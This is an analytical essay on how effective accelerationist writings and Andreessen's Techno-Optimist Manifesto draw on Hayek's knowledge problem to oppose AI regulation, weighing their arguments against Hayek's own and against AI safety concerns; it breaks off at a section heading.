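# How effective accelerationist and techno-optimist writings invoke Hayek against AI regulation

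## Hayek's argument about knowledge and planning

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was an economist and philosopher from Vienna who won a Nobel prize in 1974. In his best-known argument, aimed at socialist planning, he held that no central authority can collect and use the knowledge an economy runs on, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it has never been written down. Since 2022, writers who oppose the regulation of artificial intelligence have used the same reasoning, some of them without naming Hayek.

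Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that began in 2022. Its members want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible and oppose most regulation of it. It overlaps with techno-optimism, the view that technology and markets together solve every material problem. The best-known statement of that view is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. Free-market policy writers, who were citing Hayek long before anyone proposed regulating AI, also use his argument against AI regulation.

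Their common target is AI safety policy, meaning any public rule that aims to reduce harm from AI. The main kinds differ a great deal in how much they leave to the companies:

- incident reporting, where a company must inform a public body when one of its systems causes serious harm or comes close to it;
- testing, where the developer or an outside evaluator checks a system for dangerous abilities;
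- licensing, where nobody may build or release certain systems without official permission;
- pauses, where developers stop work on the most capable systems for a time;
- bans, where the law forbids some systems or uses outright.

Some proposals go further and would have the state take over the leading AI laboratories. Hayek's argument may apply to all of these measures or only a few, depending on what he claimed. He made most of the argument in one short essay.

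### The essay of 1945

Hayek (1945) began *The Use of Knowledge in Society* with a case where planning would be easy. If one person knew what everybody wanted, what resources existed and what people could make from them, logic alone would determine the best use of the resources. Economists had already worked out the conditions that use must meet. In brief, the rate at which one good can replace another without loss must be the same in all their uses. If a baker would give two sacks of flour for a can of fuel, and a haulier would give a can of fuel for one sack of flour, a trade could leave both better off, so the flour and fuel are not yet being put to their best use.

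Hayek accepted this mathematics but denied that it described the problem a society faces. No one ever has all the "data" the calculation starts from. Separate people hold fragments of it, which are often incomplete and sometimes contradictory. For Hayek, the economic problem is therefore how to make good use of knowledge that no one has as a whole.

Hayek defined planning in the ordinary sense as any connected set of decisions about the use of resources. Firms and households plan in this sense all the time, so the dispute was over who should do the planning. Central planning means "direction of the whole economic system according to one unified plan", while competition means planning by many separate people. Hayek also described an intermediate option, which he said many people talk about but few like once they see it. It hands the planning to organised industries, which amounts to monopoly.

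Hayek proposed to judge central planning and competition by how fully each uses the knowledge people already have. A central authority has to gather that knowledge, while competing individuals need only enough extra information to fit their plans to everyone else's. Which is easier depends on the kind of knowledge. Hayek allowed that well-chosen experts might command scientific knowledge, but he thought people had forgotten that other kinds existed.

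The other kind is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", in which almost everybody has some advantage over everybody else. Hayek's examples include a shipper who earns a living by filling the empty or half-empty holds of tramp steamers, cargo ships with no fixed route, and an estate agent whose knowledge is almost entirely of temporary opportunities. He considers knowing about a partly idle machine, or surplus stock that could bridge an interruption in supplies, just as useful to society as knowing a better technique. But people can use such knowledge only if they make the decisions themselves or actively cooperate with whoever does.

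Hayek emphasized change because this kind of knowledge goes out of date. In his view, managers struggle constantly to keep costs from rising, and goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. Planners would have a far easier task if they could instead set a detailed plan for years ahead and keep to it. Statistics do not solve this problem, because compiling them means grouping together things that differ in location, quality and other details that may be crucial to a particular decision.

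Hayek therefore argues that decisions should go to the "man on the spot". But this man knows little beyond his own surroundings, and he has to fit his decisions into an economy he cannot see. Hayek argues that prices solve this problem. A manufacturer doesn't need to know why screws of one size have become scarce, only how much harder they are to get than the other things he might use, and a price condenses that into a single number.

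Hayek's best-known example is tin. Suppose a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or one of its sources disappears. Hayek thought it very significant that it does not matter which. Tin becomes more expensive either way. A few people know of the new demand and switch supplies towards it, and others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from elsewhere. The effect spreads to tin's substitutes, to their substitutes, and to everything made from any of them. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, although hardly any of them know the cause and nobody has given an order. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network in which each producer watches a few pointers, much as an engineer watches dials.

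Hayek acknowledged that price adjustments are probably never perfect, that the price system works less well when prices are rigid, and that people were still very far from making the best use of it. He defended it by comparison, arguing that nobody had yet designed an alternative that preserves what even its critics value, such as people's freedom to choose their pursuits and use their own knowledge in them. The system also depends on property rights, since the price of tin carries information only where people can own and sell tin. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a paper that restates Hayek's argument point by point, counts both property rights and competition among the institutions the price system presupposes.

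Hayek did not call his argument the "knowledge problem". The economist Lynne Kiesling credits the label to a later economist, Don Lavoie, in *AI and Economic Calculation*, an essay on her site, Knowledge Problem.

### The socialist calculation debate

Hayek's essay came late in a debate that began in Vienna after the First World War. According to Kiesling, Otto Neurath claimed that the war had shown a government could plan a complex economy, perhaps even without money. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that where the public owns all the means of production, nobody trades in machines or raw materials, so these have no market prices and planners cannot compare the costs of different projects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* illustrates the difficulty with a planner who knows only that there is demand for wire and for jewellery, and must decide whether factories should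 make the wire from copper or platinum.

Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, accepted that planners need prices and proposed that a central board supply them. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) summarises his scheme, in which the board sets prices, watches for surpluses and shortages, and makes corrections by trial and error. Lange jokingly promised Mises a statue in the marble halls of the future Central Planning Board, and Hayek repeated the joke. Hayek was already in the debate when Lange made his proposal. Hayek's 1947 preface to his collection *Individualism and Economic Order* traces two of its essays to a 1935 volume, *Collectivist Economic Planning*.

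Lange's board is harder to argue against than a planner with no prices at all, because factory managers would still have prices to respond to. The reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, is that buyers and sellers create prices continuously by accepting and refusing offers. They are the first to have the relevant information, and often the only ones, so a board that revises its price list from time to time would get that information late or not at all.

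### Discovery, order and conceit

In the 1945 essay, Hayek wrote mostly about facts that someone already knows. He allowed that a single mind holding all of them could conceivably reach the market's solution. Hayek (2002), in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English translation of a 1968 lecture, went further and described competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. People hold races because they don't know who will win, and in the same way they need markets to learn which goods are scarce, or which things are goods at all. He accepted that in the cases of interest nobody can measure how well competition has worked, because nobody knows what it should have found. One can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not.

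A market of this kind is a spontaneous order, a working pattern that arises from many people's actions without anyone designing it. Language is the usual example. On this view, to paraphrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people don't need an authority to set the price of rice, just as they don't need one to choose the word for it.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) criticized his fellow economists for relying on a correlation they could measure and ignoring causes they could not. Based on that correlation, they had advised governments to secure full employment by keeping up total spending, which he said had caused inflation and would lead to worse unemployment. The pretence was to act as if one knew enough to steer a complex society, when one can predict only the general pattern of events. He feared that this mistake would also give some people new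 power to coerce others.

Hayek's last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), takes its title from his phrase for the belief that "man is able to shape the world around him according to his wishes". The book treats socialism as a factual error about how people generate and use knowledge. It extends the argument from prices, which Hayek had illustrated with the example of tin, to morals, property and law, which in his account also grew up without a designer. Conceit is an attitude that a hostile reader can find behind almost any law, so it is harder to check for than a single plan for a whole economy.

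### Two questions about AI and planning

E/acc writers and their allies invoke Hayek when they argue about whether governments may regulate AI. Economists who write about Hayek and AI more often ask whether AI could make a planned economy work.

The idea that computers could replace market prices predates modern AI. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962 as a way to allocate resources without market prices, and Lange came to describe the market as a "computing device of the pre-electronic age". If the planner's problem is slow calculation, faster computers should solve it.

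Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give the most careful modern version of Hayek's argument. They argue that AI can record local knowledge that used to stay in people's heads, and can process far more of it in one place. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. They prove Hayek's conclusion for the case where the managers' knowledge cannot leave them. Total output is then higher when the managers own their premises and equipment, because ownership gives them more reason to keep learning what the neighbourhood likes.

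The result can reverse once headquarters can acquire the knowledge. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could get without headquarters. Under the model's rule for dividing the proceeds, the part of a manager's incentive that depends on who owns the assets is proportional to λ/6 with central ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 with local ownership. Central ownership is therefore sure to do better when λ > 1 + 3α. If the manager could get a third of the uncoordinated return without headquarters, coordination would have to more than double the return. The threshold is higher if headquarters can handle only some of its sites at once, and AI lowers it by increasing the number of sites headquarters can handle.

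Much of their evidence comes from shops. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to decide when each outlet should mix dough and when it should hand out free samples, and Walmart's category managers choose what every store stocks. But these firms buy their supplies at prices set by competition in a wider market, and a planner of the whole economy would have no such prices to consult. The examples show that AI may enlarge firms, but they are weak evidence that it could replace the market.

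Direct comparisons of a planner and a market exist only in simulation. Fernández Salguero examined a program that generates artificial economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms and scores each system by a combined measure of welfare loss. Across ten such economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10 and the ordinary market's was 0.31. He cautions against reading this as a victory for planning, because the planner works directly from the table of which industries supply which, while the market firms do not use it. In a typical simulated economy, about 41 per cent of sectors also have no firms. Innovation enters only as a penalty term, so neither system discovers new products, and the simulation does not test Hayek's 1968 argument.

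Most replies to the idea of AI planning rest on that argument. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a column from the Dutch pension investor APG, points out that consumers were not clamouring for an iPhone in 2006, and that the demand became visible only after Apple had taken the risk of making one. An article for the IMF (2025) adds that Soviet planners could manage standardised operations but faltered when technology was uncertain. Kiesling goes further and holds that AI cannot calculate economically without human input, because only people care about one outcome more than another. Her claim is easier to challenge because it depends on what machines cannot do. The point about discovery would hold even for a very clever machine, because it would still have to try things out and someone would have to decide which trials to fund.

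AI companies have also started to apply Hayek to their own products. DBx (2026), on the blog Cafe Hayek, quotes a Wall Street Journal report from July in which the company Thinking Machines cites Hayek to argue against pooling everyone's knowledge in one centralised intelligence. DBx comments that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

None of this settles whether governments may regulate AI. Someone can think central planning is hopeless and still want strict tests for AI systems, or expect AI to make planning feasible and still want no rules for its developers. Regulation may even work against centralisation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list merger control, privacy law and requirements for human oversight among the forces that could keep decisions dispersed. APG's columnist wants governments to stop a single AI giant from dominating, because a monopolist working closely with the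 state would come close to central planning. A writer who uses Hayek's 1945 essay to argue against AI safety policy has to add a premise. Acemoglu (2023) spells out one such premise, that rules on the release of new products can hamper an economy's adaptation in the same way as price controls.

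## The founding posts of effective accelerationism, 2022 to 2023

The founders of e/acc came to distrust regulators for reasons much like Hayek's, but they started from physics and engineering. In *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova traces the movement to late-night conversations during the pandemic on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. The pseudonymous user Beff Jezos announced e/acc in a tweet in May 2022. Many of the group worked for large technology companies and disliked working there. Jezos later said that e/acc came from talented engineers "crushed by top-down bureaucracy", so they objected to their employers' hierarchies first. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google X and then founded the computing company Extropic.

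The earliest e/acc writing contains more cosmology than economics. One manifesto, as quoted by Studio Dirt, describes the universe as an optimisation process that creates ever-expanding life. A fuller argument followed on 10 July 2022, when Jezos and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord (2022), explained in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* why they expected top-down control of technology to fail. The *Notes* are a list of bullet points that the two say they put together quickly, and they contain neither Hayek's name nor the word "price".

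### Five objections to top-down control

Jezos and bayeslord set markets and competition against "top-down optimal control". In engineering, an optimal controller measures the state of a system, uses a model to predict how it will respond, and chooses the inputs that best steer it towards a goal, as an autopilot does with an aircraft. In the *Notes*, the regulator is the controller, civilisation is the system, and a new regulation is a sudden change to one of the settings. The two founders give five reasons why controlling civilisation this way cannot work.

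They begin with the regulator's models, which they call first-order or second-order. A first-order model covers a rule's direct effect, and a second-order model adds the effects of that effect. In Hayek's tin example, the consequences continue well past the second step, so a second-order model would miss most of them. But Hayek thought people could still predict general patterns, and for some rules that is enough. For example, an inspector can know that bad brakes cause crashes without knowing which car will crash.

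The next objection is partial observability. Engineers call a system observable if they can work out its internal state from what they can measure, and Jezos and bayeslord argue that nobody can do this for a society. This objection is the closest to Hayek's 1945 essay, but the two accounts differ on why the data are missing. The *Notes* attributes the gap to poor measurement and transmission. In Hayek's account, better instruments would not help a planner much, because the planner would also need the people with local knowledge to act on it.

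Jezos and bayeslord then go further than Hayek, who had allowed that a mind with all the facts might match the market. They argue that even total surveillance would fail, because planners would still have to reduce what they saw to models that humans can interpret. But an AI system need not reason in terms that humans can follow, so this objection applies only to human planners. That is a large exception for a movement that expects machine intelligence to overtake ours.

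The *Notes* also call society chaotic, meaning that small errors about its present state grow quickly. If an error doubled every month, after seven months a 1 per cent error would be larger than the quantity being measured. This is as good a reason to doubt that an unregulated economy will turn out well as it is to doubt a regulator's forecast. The *Notes* do not answer this objection with evidence, and describe e/acc as having "faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

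A third objection is that information decays as it moves up a hierarchy. If each layer of an organisation passed on 90 per cent of what it heard, about 59 per cent would survive five layers. Hayek made a similar complaint about statistics, but he did not object to losing information as such, since a price also leaves out almost everything. Jezos and bayeslord write that capitalism assigns resources to whatever is useful to civilisation, but they offer no equivalent of prices. They never explain how two firms that know nothing of each other coordinate their plans, a question that takes up half of Hayek's essay.

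Fourth, top-down control cannot withstand the "corruption of root nodes". The root of a hierarchy is its top, and a bad instruction given there reaches every branch. "Corruption" could mean damaged information or dishonest officials, and the argument works with either. Hayek's 1945 argument depends on neither, because his planner fails even when honest and, by ordinary standards, well informed. This objection is about power, so someone who rejected the knowledge problem altogether could still accept it.

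The last objection is that controllers suppress variety because uniform things are easier to steer, and that a more varied and adaptable system eventually overtakes them. Here the *Notes* come close to Hayek's 1968 lecture on competition as a discovery procedure, although Jezos and bayeslord appeal to a theorem from population genetics, while Hayek offered no measure of the benefit. They seem to object more to uniform rules than to rules in general. They condemn "over-regulating" technologies, which leaves room for some rules, and in an aside they praise Balaji Srinivasan's idea of network states, new jurisdictions with different systems of government that would compete for members and capital.

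*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a legal version of the argument and, unlike the *Notes*, names Hayek. Starting from his "dispersed bits" of knowledge, it argues that a legislature trying to maximise welfare with a general rule would need to know both scientific facts and the circumstances and preferences of individuals. Hayek separated these two kinds of knowledge and was willing to leave the scientific kind to experts, a distinction Jezos and bayeslord do not make. For example, whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen is mostly a scientific question, while whether a small clinic should use the same model to draft its letters depends on the clinic.

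### Thermodynamics and Nick Land in place of prices

The *Notes* explain the market through thermodynamics rather than through prices, as Hayek did. The argument starts from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter driven by an outside source of energy rearranges itself to absorb more of it. Jezos and bayeslord take this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. In their account, life does this by replicating, and intelligence does it faster by finding patterns in its surroundings. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" made of many intelligent agents, and conclude that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence because it moves resources among them.

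*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post that examines this reasoning, describes its central idea as a simple physical principle that favours ever more complex and productive life. The *Notes* offer no calculation to support the long step from England's physics to stock markets. Even if the tendency is real, it does not follow that anyone should help it along, since gardeners pull up weeds even though weeds also capture energy and multiply.

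Jezos and bayeslord credit the view of capitalism as intelligence to Nick Land, a British philosopher whose writings from the 1990s they treat as the founding texts of accelerationism. Land's version is much darker. According to e-flux, he saw capitalism as the real agent of history, heading for a technological singularity, and thought humans might eventually hold it back. The e/acc founders accept his description of the process but think it is good, so they want to speed it up. They say e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life.

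This view differs greatly from Hayek's. He held that a spontaneous order has no goal of its own, and he valued the freedom it leaves people to choose theirs. Jezos and bayeslord measure success by the growth of civilisation, and they admire markets for serving that end. If a central authority could make civilisation grow faster, it would be preferable by their standard, and only their five objections would count against it. Hayek would also have objected on behalf of the people who wanted something else.

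Critics have attacked e/acc's faith in markets more than its physics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence (2026)* argues that the movement's trust in technology is less worrying than its trust in markets to guide technology, and objects that e/acc would manage 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system. One can also describe markets in computing terms without reaching e/acc's conclusions. According to Fernández Salguero's summary, the economists Bowles, Kirman and Sethi read Hayek's market as an algorithm but deny that this proves the case for laissez-faire. How well the algorithm runs depends on the institutions around it, the amount of competition, and the kind of knowledge it has to process.

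The founders were less hostile to safety work than their slogans suggest. Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis that both repeatedly said they supported efforts to align AI with human welfare, and that bayeslord called reliability engineering "valuable work". In an informal Twitter poll, people who used the e/acc label were split about evenly between left and right.

### The conversation with Andreessen

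In March 2023 Jezos and bayeslord discussed their ideas on Twitter Spaces with Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, and Marc Andreessen, whose October 2023 manifesto would pay tribute to e/acc accounts. The informal transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, gives only approximate wording. Nobody in it names Hayek. Prices come up once, when Jezos predicts that OpenAI will start cheap and charge more later.

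Bayeslord said that a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, helped prompt e/acc, and loosely paraphrased it as recommending a global panopticon, predictive policing and a world government. Hayek's argument would be strong against such a scheme, but the speakers used the same reasoning against much smaller proposals, such as licences for training large models and controls on the chips that AI runs on. Bayeslord joked that a regulator for matrix multiplication would leave algorithms stuck in phase 3 trials, like new drugs.

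Bayeslord comes closest to Hayek in the conversation when complaining about hubris. Bayeslord said that people are fooling themselves if they think they can write down rules that steer an incredibly complex system where they want it to go. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* quotes Hayek's sentence from *The Fatal Conceit* that the task of economics is to show people how little they know about what they imagine they can design. But bayeslord added that controlling the system for a day or a week might be all right, while the idea becomes laughable over thousands or millions of years. This is a large concession, because a safety test concerns a model that already exists and is about to go on sale.

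Andreessen also invoked socialism, but with a different argument. He described a "priestly class of intellectuals" in San Francisco or Oxford who work out the best path for civilisation and use the power of the state to impose it, and he called this "the communist impulse". He compared them to Lenin, the popes and Plato's philosopher kings. His main worry was that such people would rule for their own benefit, and he did not mention Mises or the calculation debate. Andreessen also summarised Land for the others, while warning that he was no expert. In his summary, a company is already a crude AI made of people and machines, and engineers are now starting to build a real one.

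Jezos's only checkable example was COVID policy. He said that China had a single policy while each American state chose its own, so the United States could compare results and found the best trade-off much sooner. He gave no figures. The example is also awkward because a virus crosses state lines, so one state's mistake affects its neighbours too. If the example holds, it favours letting each American state write its own AI law.

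In this conversation, "top down" covers much more than central planning did for Hayek, who did not object to planning inside firms. Jezos also applied the term to OpenAI, and bet that millions of developers experimenting freely would beat 200 researchers in San Francisco. He described e/acc itself as the "inverse design of a culture". This means choosing the behaviour one wants and working back to the beliefs that would produce it, a plan Hayek might well have called a fatal conceit.

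Verdon made the same case under his own name in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), a transcript of another Twitter Space. He told would-be planners to "have some humility", because the economy already organises itself and is probably better than they are at directing capital to useful technologies. The argument is recognisably Hayek's, but Verdon did not attribute it to him. Much of what Verdon added was about power. He asked who would keep a central safety body in check, and he rejected any rule that made people register a graphics chip as if it were a gun. The libertarian magazine Reason made a similar comparison in the title of its interview with him, *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), by asking whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI". The chapter list for Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* includes the physics framework and the centralisation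 of power, but not Hayek.

The founders may still have read Hayek. Ideas like his have circulated in Silicon Valley for decades, often without his name. Sympathisers also trace the movement to other sources. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) welcomes the movement's "radically libertarian slant" and compares it with extropianism, a philosophy of technological optimism from the 1990s.

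### Fisher's theorem and shared failures

The *Notes* contain one piece of mathematics that is meant to show why variety matters. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher proved that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate that depends on how much fitness varies within it. Fitness here means the average number of surviving offspring. In the simplest case, where offspring are exactly like their parents and fitnesses stay fixed, the rise in one generation is

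rise in mean fitness = variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

Suppose that half of a population of 1,000 has fitness 1.0 and the other half 1.2. The mean is 1.1. Each individual is 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01, and the formula predicts a rise of 0.01/1.1, about 0.009. Counting offspring gives the same answer. The first 500 leave 500 offspring and the other 500 leave 600. The fitter type now makes up 600 of 1,100, and mean fitness has risen from 1.1 to about 1.109. If the two fitnesses were 0.9 and 1.3, the mean would be the same, but the variance and the rise would be four times as large. If everyone had fitness 1.1, mean fitness would not change.

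Jezos and bayeslord conclude that a civilisation has to maintain its variance to adapt. The arithmetic partly supports them, because selection uses up variance. In the example, the fitter type reaches about 99 per cent of the population after 25 generations, and improvement then almost stops at a fitness just under 1.2. Anything better has to come from new variants, and a regulator who forbids experiments cuts off their supply. Jezos repeated the point to Andreessen in 2023 and admitted that more variance brings "more potential for downside" along with the upside.

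Applying the theorem to companies requires several assumptions. Capital or market share has to stand in for offspring, and copying has to stand in for inheritance, though it is much less exact. Fitnesses also have to stay constant during selection, but a powerful new technology changes the conditions for everyone. Finally, fitness only measures what spreads, so a company that grows by pushing its costs onto other people counts as very fit.

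The assumption that matters most for AI safety is that a failure removes only the variant that failed. An unfit beetle dies without killing the other beetles, and a bankrupt bakery leaves the bakery across the street open. If the fitter type in the example also had a 1 per cent chance in each generation of killing the entire population, both types included, the chance of extinction over the 25 generations it needs to take over would be about 22 per cent. More variety would then mean more chances to lose everything, and ten independent dangers of that size would raise the probability to about 92 per cent. In the populations that survived, mean fitness would climb exactly as before, so anyone who watched only fitness would get no warning.

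The two sides disagree in large part about whether AI is like the bakery or like the altered example. In May 2023, leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". If they are right, Fisher's theorem cannot support the policy that Jezos and bayeslord draw from it.

The best accelerationist reply is that a central authority's failure would also affect everyone. This is the root-node objection, and it is stronger here than in its original context. A single regulator imposes the same mistake on every developer, whereas developers deciding separately make different ones. Verdon warned in the AlphaGrowth conversation that if the authority also controls the strongest AI, it could use that AI to keep itself in power. He added that a free market would be unlikely to search for dangerous viruses because they aren't profitable, whereas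 researchers have searched for them in the name of safety. He blamed such research for COVID, whose origin remains disputed.

In the *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* transcript, Bayeslord contributed an idea called "alpha dissipation". Alpha is traders' slang for an edge. If a few companies keep very capable models to themselves while the rest of society stays as it is, anyone who builds or steals such a model for bad purposes has an enormous edge. If capable models spread early and widely, banks, hospitals and software projects adapt as they go, and the edge shrinks. No central body could carry out all that adaptation, because it has to happen in too many places at once. This e/acc argument really is about local knowledge, and it is probably the most Hayekian thing either founder said.

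The reply works well against a world government or a state monopoly on AI. It is weaker against a rule that companies must report serious incidents, because such a rule would leave every variant in place and help companies learn from each other's failures. Alpha dissipation also depends on defenders adapting at least as fast as attackers, and on early failures being small enough to learn from. Masad pointed out in the same conversation that once a model's weights are on BitTorrent, nobody can lock them down again. He meant this as good news, but it also means that nobody could withdraw such a model if it turned out to be dangerous.

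## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto, October 2023

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) invokes Hayek to explain why markets work and lists him at the end among the thinkers Andreessen admires. Andreessen had also spoken in the Twitter Spaces conversation of March 2023, where nobody named Hayek. The manifesto appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm he co-founded, which invests in AI companies. It runs to about 5,000 words in 15 short sections, and most of its sentences are statements of belief. The firm still promotes it, and on 1 January 2026 reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode in which the firm's two founders discuss it.

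*Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism*, a sympathetic review from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, explains the manifesto's style by arguing that people write manifestos to rally supporters and provoke opponents into revealing themselves, not to persuade. That seems right, and it means readers have to work out most of the steps between Hayek and AI themselves.

### Hayek's ideas in the manifesto

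Andreessen names Hayek twice and uses his ideas in several other places, mostly in the section on markets. He writes there that prices "encode information about supply and demand", which is the main point of Hayek's 1945 essay. He then calls the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". The phrase "a discovery machine" matches Hayek's 1968 lecture on competition as a discovery procedure, and Hayek also described the price system as a kind of machinery. The phrase "a form of intelligence" is closer to the e/acc *Notes* of 2022.

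If the market is a way of discovering things, nobody can say beforehand what it will find. Yet Andreessen expects an upward spiral that never ends and as many prices as possible falling to effectively zero, and he thinks the world's population could quite easily reach 50 billion or more. Hayek thought people could still predict general patterns, such as that societies with free competition will grow richer than planned ones, but Andreessen's figures go well beyond that.

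The manifesto also claims that central economic planning "elevates the worst of us". This recalls a chapter of Hayek's 1944 book *The Road to Serfdom* called "Why the Worst Get on Top", which argues that planning rewards people who are willing to coerce others. That argument is about power, so it would hold even if the planners knew everything they needed to know.

Later, in a list of values, Andreessen writes that techno-optimists believe in "local knowledge, the people with actual information making decisions, not in playing God". In the next line he praises variance, a favourite word of Jezos and bayeslord. In the section on enemies, he accuses credentialed experts of playing God "with everyone else's lives" and never suffering the consequences. He therefore objects both that experts lack information and that they don't suffer for their mistakes. The second objection could apply equally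 to a company whose product harms people who have no way to hold it accountable.

Andreessen also adopts what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the Constrained Vision, the view that human beings are limited and that institutions should take them as they are. He contrasts it with a vision of "Utopia, Communism, and Expertise". Hayek would have recognised the first two as ideas he opposed, but he was less hostile to expertise, at least in science.

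The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints", which Andreessen offers "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". The first two are the Twitter accounts of Jezos and bayeslord. The list also includes Hayek, Ludwig von Mises and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand. Andreessen promises that anyone who reads these people will become a techno-optimist too, but they disagree on the point for which he uses Hayek. Hayek spent the last pages of the 1945 essay criticising one of the other saints, the economist Joseph Schumpeter, for reasoning as if one mind could hold all the facts. In *Engineers and Planners*, Hayek quoted another, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, as saying that a society is fully scientific only if someone has created it deliberately to fulfil certain purposes, and blamed that way of thinking for the drift towards socialism.

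### The paragraph on the knowledge problem

In one five-sentence paragraph, Andreessen writes that Hayek's knowledge problem "overwhelms any centralized economic system". He argues that all actual information is at the edges, with the people closest to the buyer, while the centre, removed from both buyer and seller, "knows nothing". He adds that production and consumption are too complex to plan, and that centralisation "will starve you to death".

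Much of this is faithful to Hayek's 1945 essay. Andreessen also opposes running an economic system from one place, and he wants decisions made by the same people Hayek did. Like Hayek, he attributes the failure of planning to the limits of what planners can know, whereas in the March conversation he had talked mainly about intellectuals ruling for their own benefit.

But "knows nothing" is a much stronger claim than Hayek needed. In *Engineers and Planners* he wrote that all the people together will always know infinitely more than the most competent authority, but that authority could still know quite a lot. If the centre knew nothing, every public rule would be a guess, and nobody would need to look at the details of any of them. On Hayek's version, one has to ask what regulators would need to know to write a particular rule, and whether they could know it.

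Andreessen also overstates how much people at the edges of the economy know. Hayek's man on the spot needs information about the wider economy in addition to his local knowledge, and he gets it from prices. The people with useful knowledge aren't always close to the buyer, either. Hayek's shipper knows which holds are empty, and his factory manager knows which machine is idle.

In the manifesto, Andreessen also gives complexity as the reason planning fails, while Hayek in 1945 put more weight on change and on facts that never reach the planner. Andreessen has a particular reason to prefer Hayek's explanation, because a few sections later he calls AI "a universal problem solver", and such a machine ought to remove the planner's difficulty if complexity were the only one.

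The line about starvation has a historical basis, since famines followed the forced collectivisation of farms in the Soviet Union and China. But rules on testing AI models are a very different kind of measure from collectivisation, and the paragraph is about what an economy should produce and for whom, with no mention of AI or regulation.

Even as an account of exchange, the manifesto leaves out the people whom most AI safety policy is meant to protect. Andreessen writes that both sides benefit from a sale or it doesn't happen. Suppose a criminal gang pays for access to an AI model and uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The gang and the vendor both benefit, but the hospital had no part in the sale, and the price carries no information about the damage. The market discipline he describes, in which sellers learn or go out of business when buyers stop coming, doesn't protect the hospital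 either, because the satisfied gang will keep buying.

Andreessen lists basic research, welfare programmes and national defence among the things that market wealth should pay for. Governments run armies from the top, so he must believe that some central authorities know enough to do some jobs. The dispute is over whether regulating AI is one of those jobs, and his paragraph on Hayek does not address that question.

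### Murder and the list of enemies

The manifesto's passage on AI, in the section on intelligence, does not mention Hayek. Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that it is "a form of murder" when people die whom AI could have saved had it not been stopped from being built. His examples of what AI could fix include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

Andreessen counts only the lives lost by delaying AI, not those that regulation might save. If an AI system would save 40,000 lives a year, delaying it three months for a safety test would lose 10,000 lives. If the test has a 2 per cent chance of preventing an accident that would kill a million people, it saves 20,000 lives on average, so skipping it would lead to more deaths. If the chance is only half a per cent, the test saves 5,000 lives on average, fewer than the delay loses. Someone who took Hayek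 seriously might add that nobody knows with any confidence how many lives would be lost to delay or saved by testing, which is a reason for caution about calling either side murderers.

The manifesto connects AI safety to socialism later, in a section called "The Enemy". Andreessen describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has run for six decades under a dozen names. He lists "existential risk" first, and the others include "sustainability", "Precautionary Principle", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He says the campaign is based on "zombie ideas, many derived from Communism". A few lines later, he lists central planning as an enemy, along with statism, authoritarianism, collectivism and socialism.

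That is the text's only link between Hayek's argument and AI safety policy, and it relies on juxtaposition. Andreessen does not say which of the ideas come from communism, or how. Risk management would be a strange candidate, since banks and insurers practice it routinely. Worry about human extinction has no obvious tie to public ownership either. Even if an idea did come from a communist, its origin would have no bearing on whether it was true.

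The word "regulation" does not appear in the manifesto, although "regulatory capture" does. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), published the next day, still interpreted Andreessen as arguing that a focus on regulating technology or on its harms could deprive the world of breakthroughs on the scale of electricity and vaccines. It also complained that he ignored or belittled evidence of social and economic harm.

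Andreessen treats his opponents differently from how Hayek treated his. By 1945, Hayek was glad that the dispute over prices no longer split entirely along political lines, and he attributed the remaining disagreement to intellectual differences about method. Andreessen begins in the same way, by saying that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people. But later in the same section he says that the people who hold those ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage, and offers to help them out of their pain.

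### "Why AI Will Save the World"

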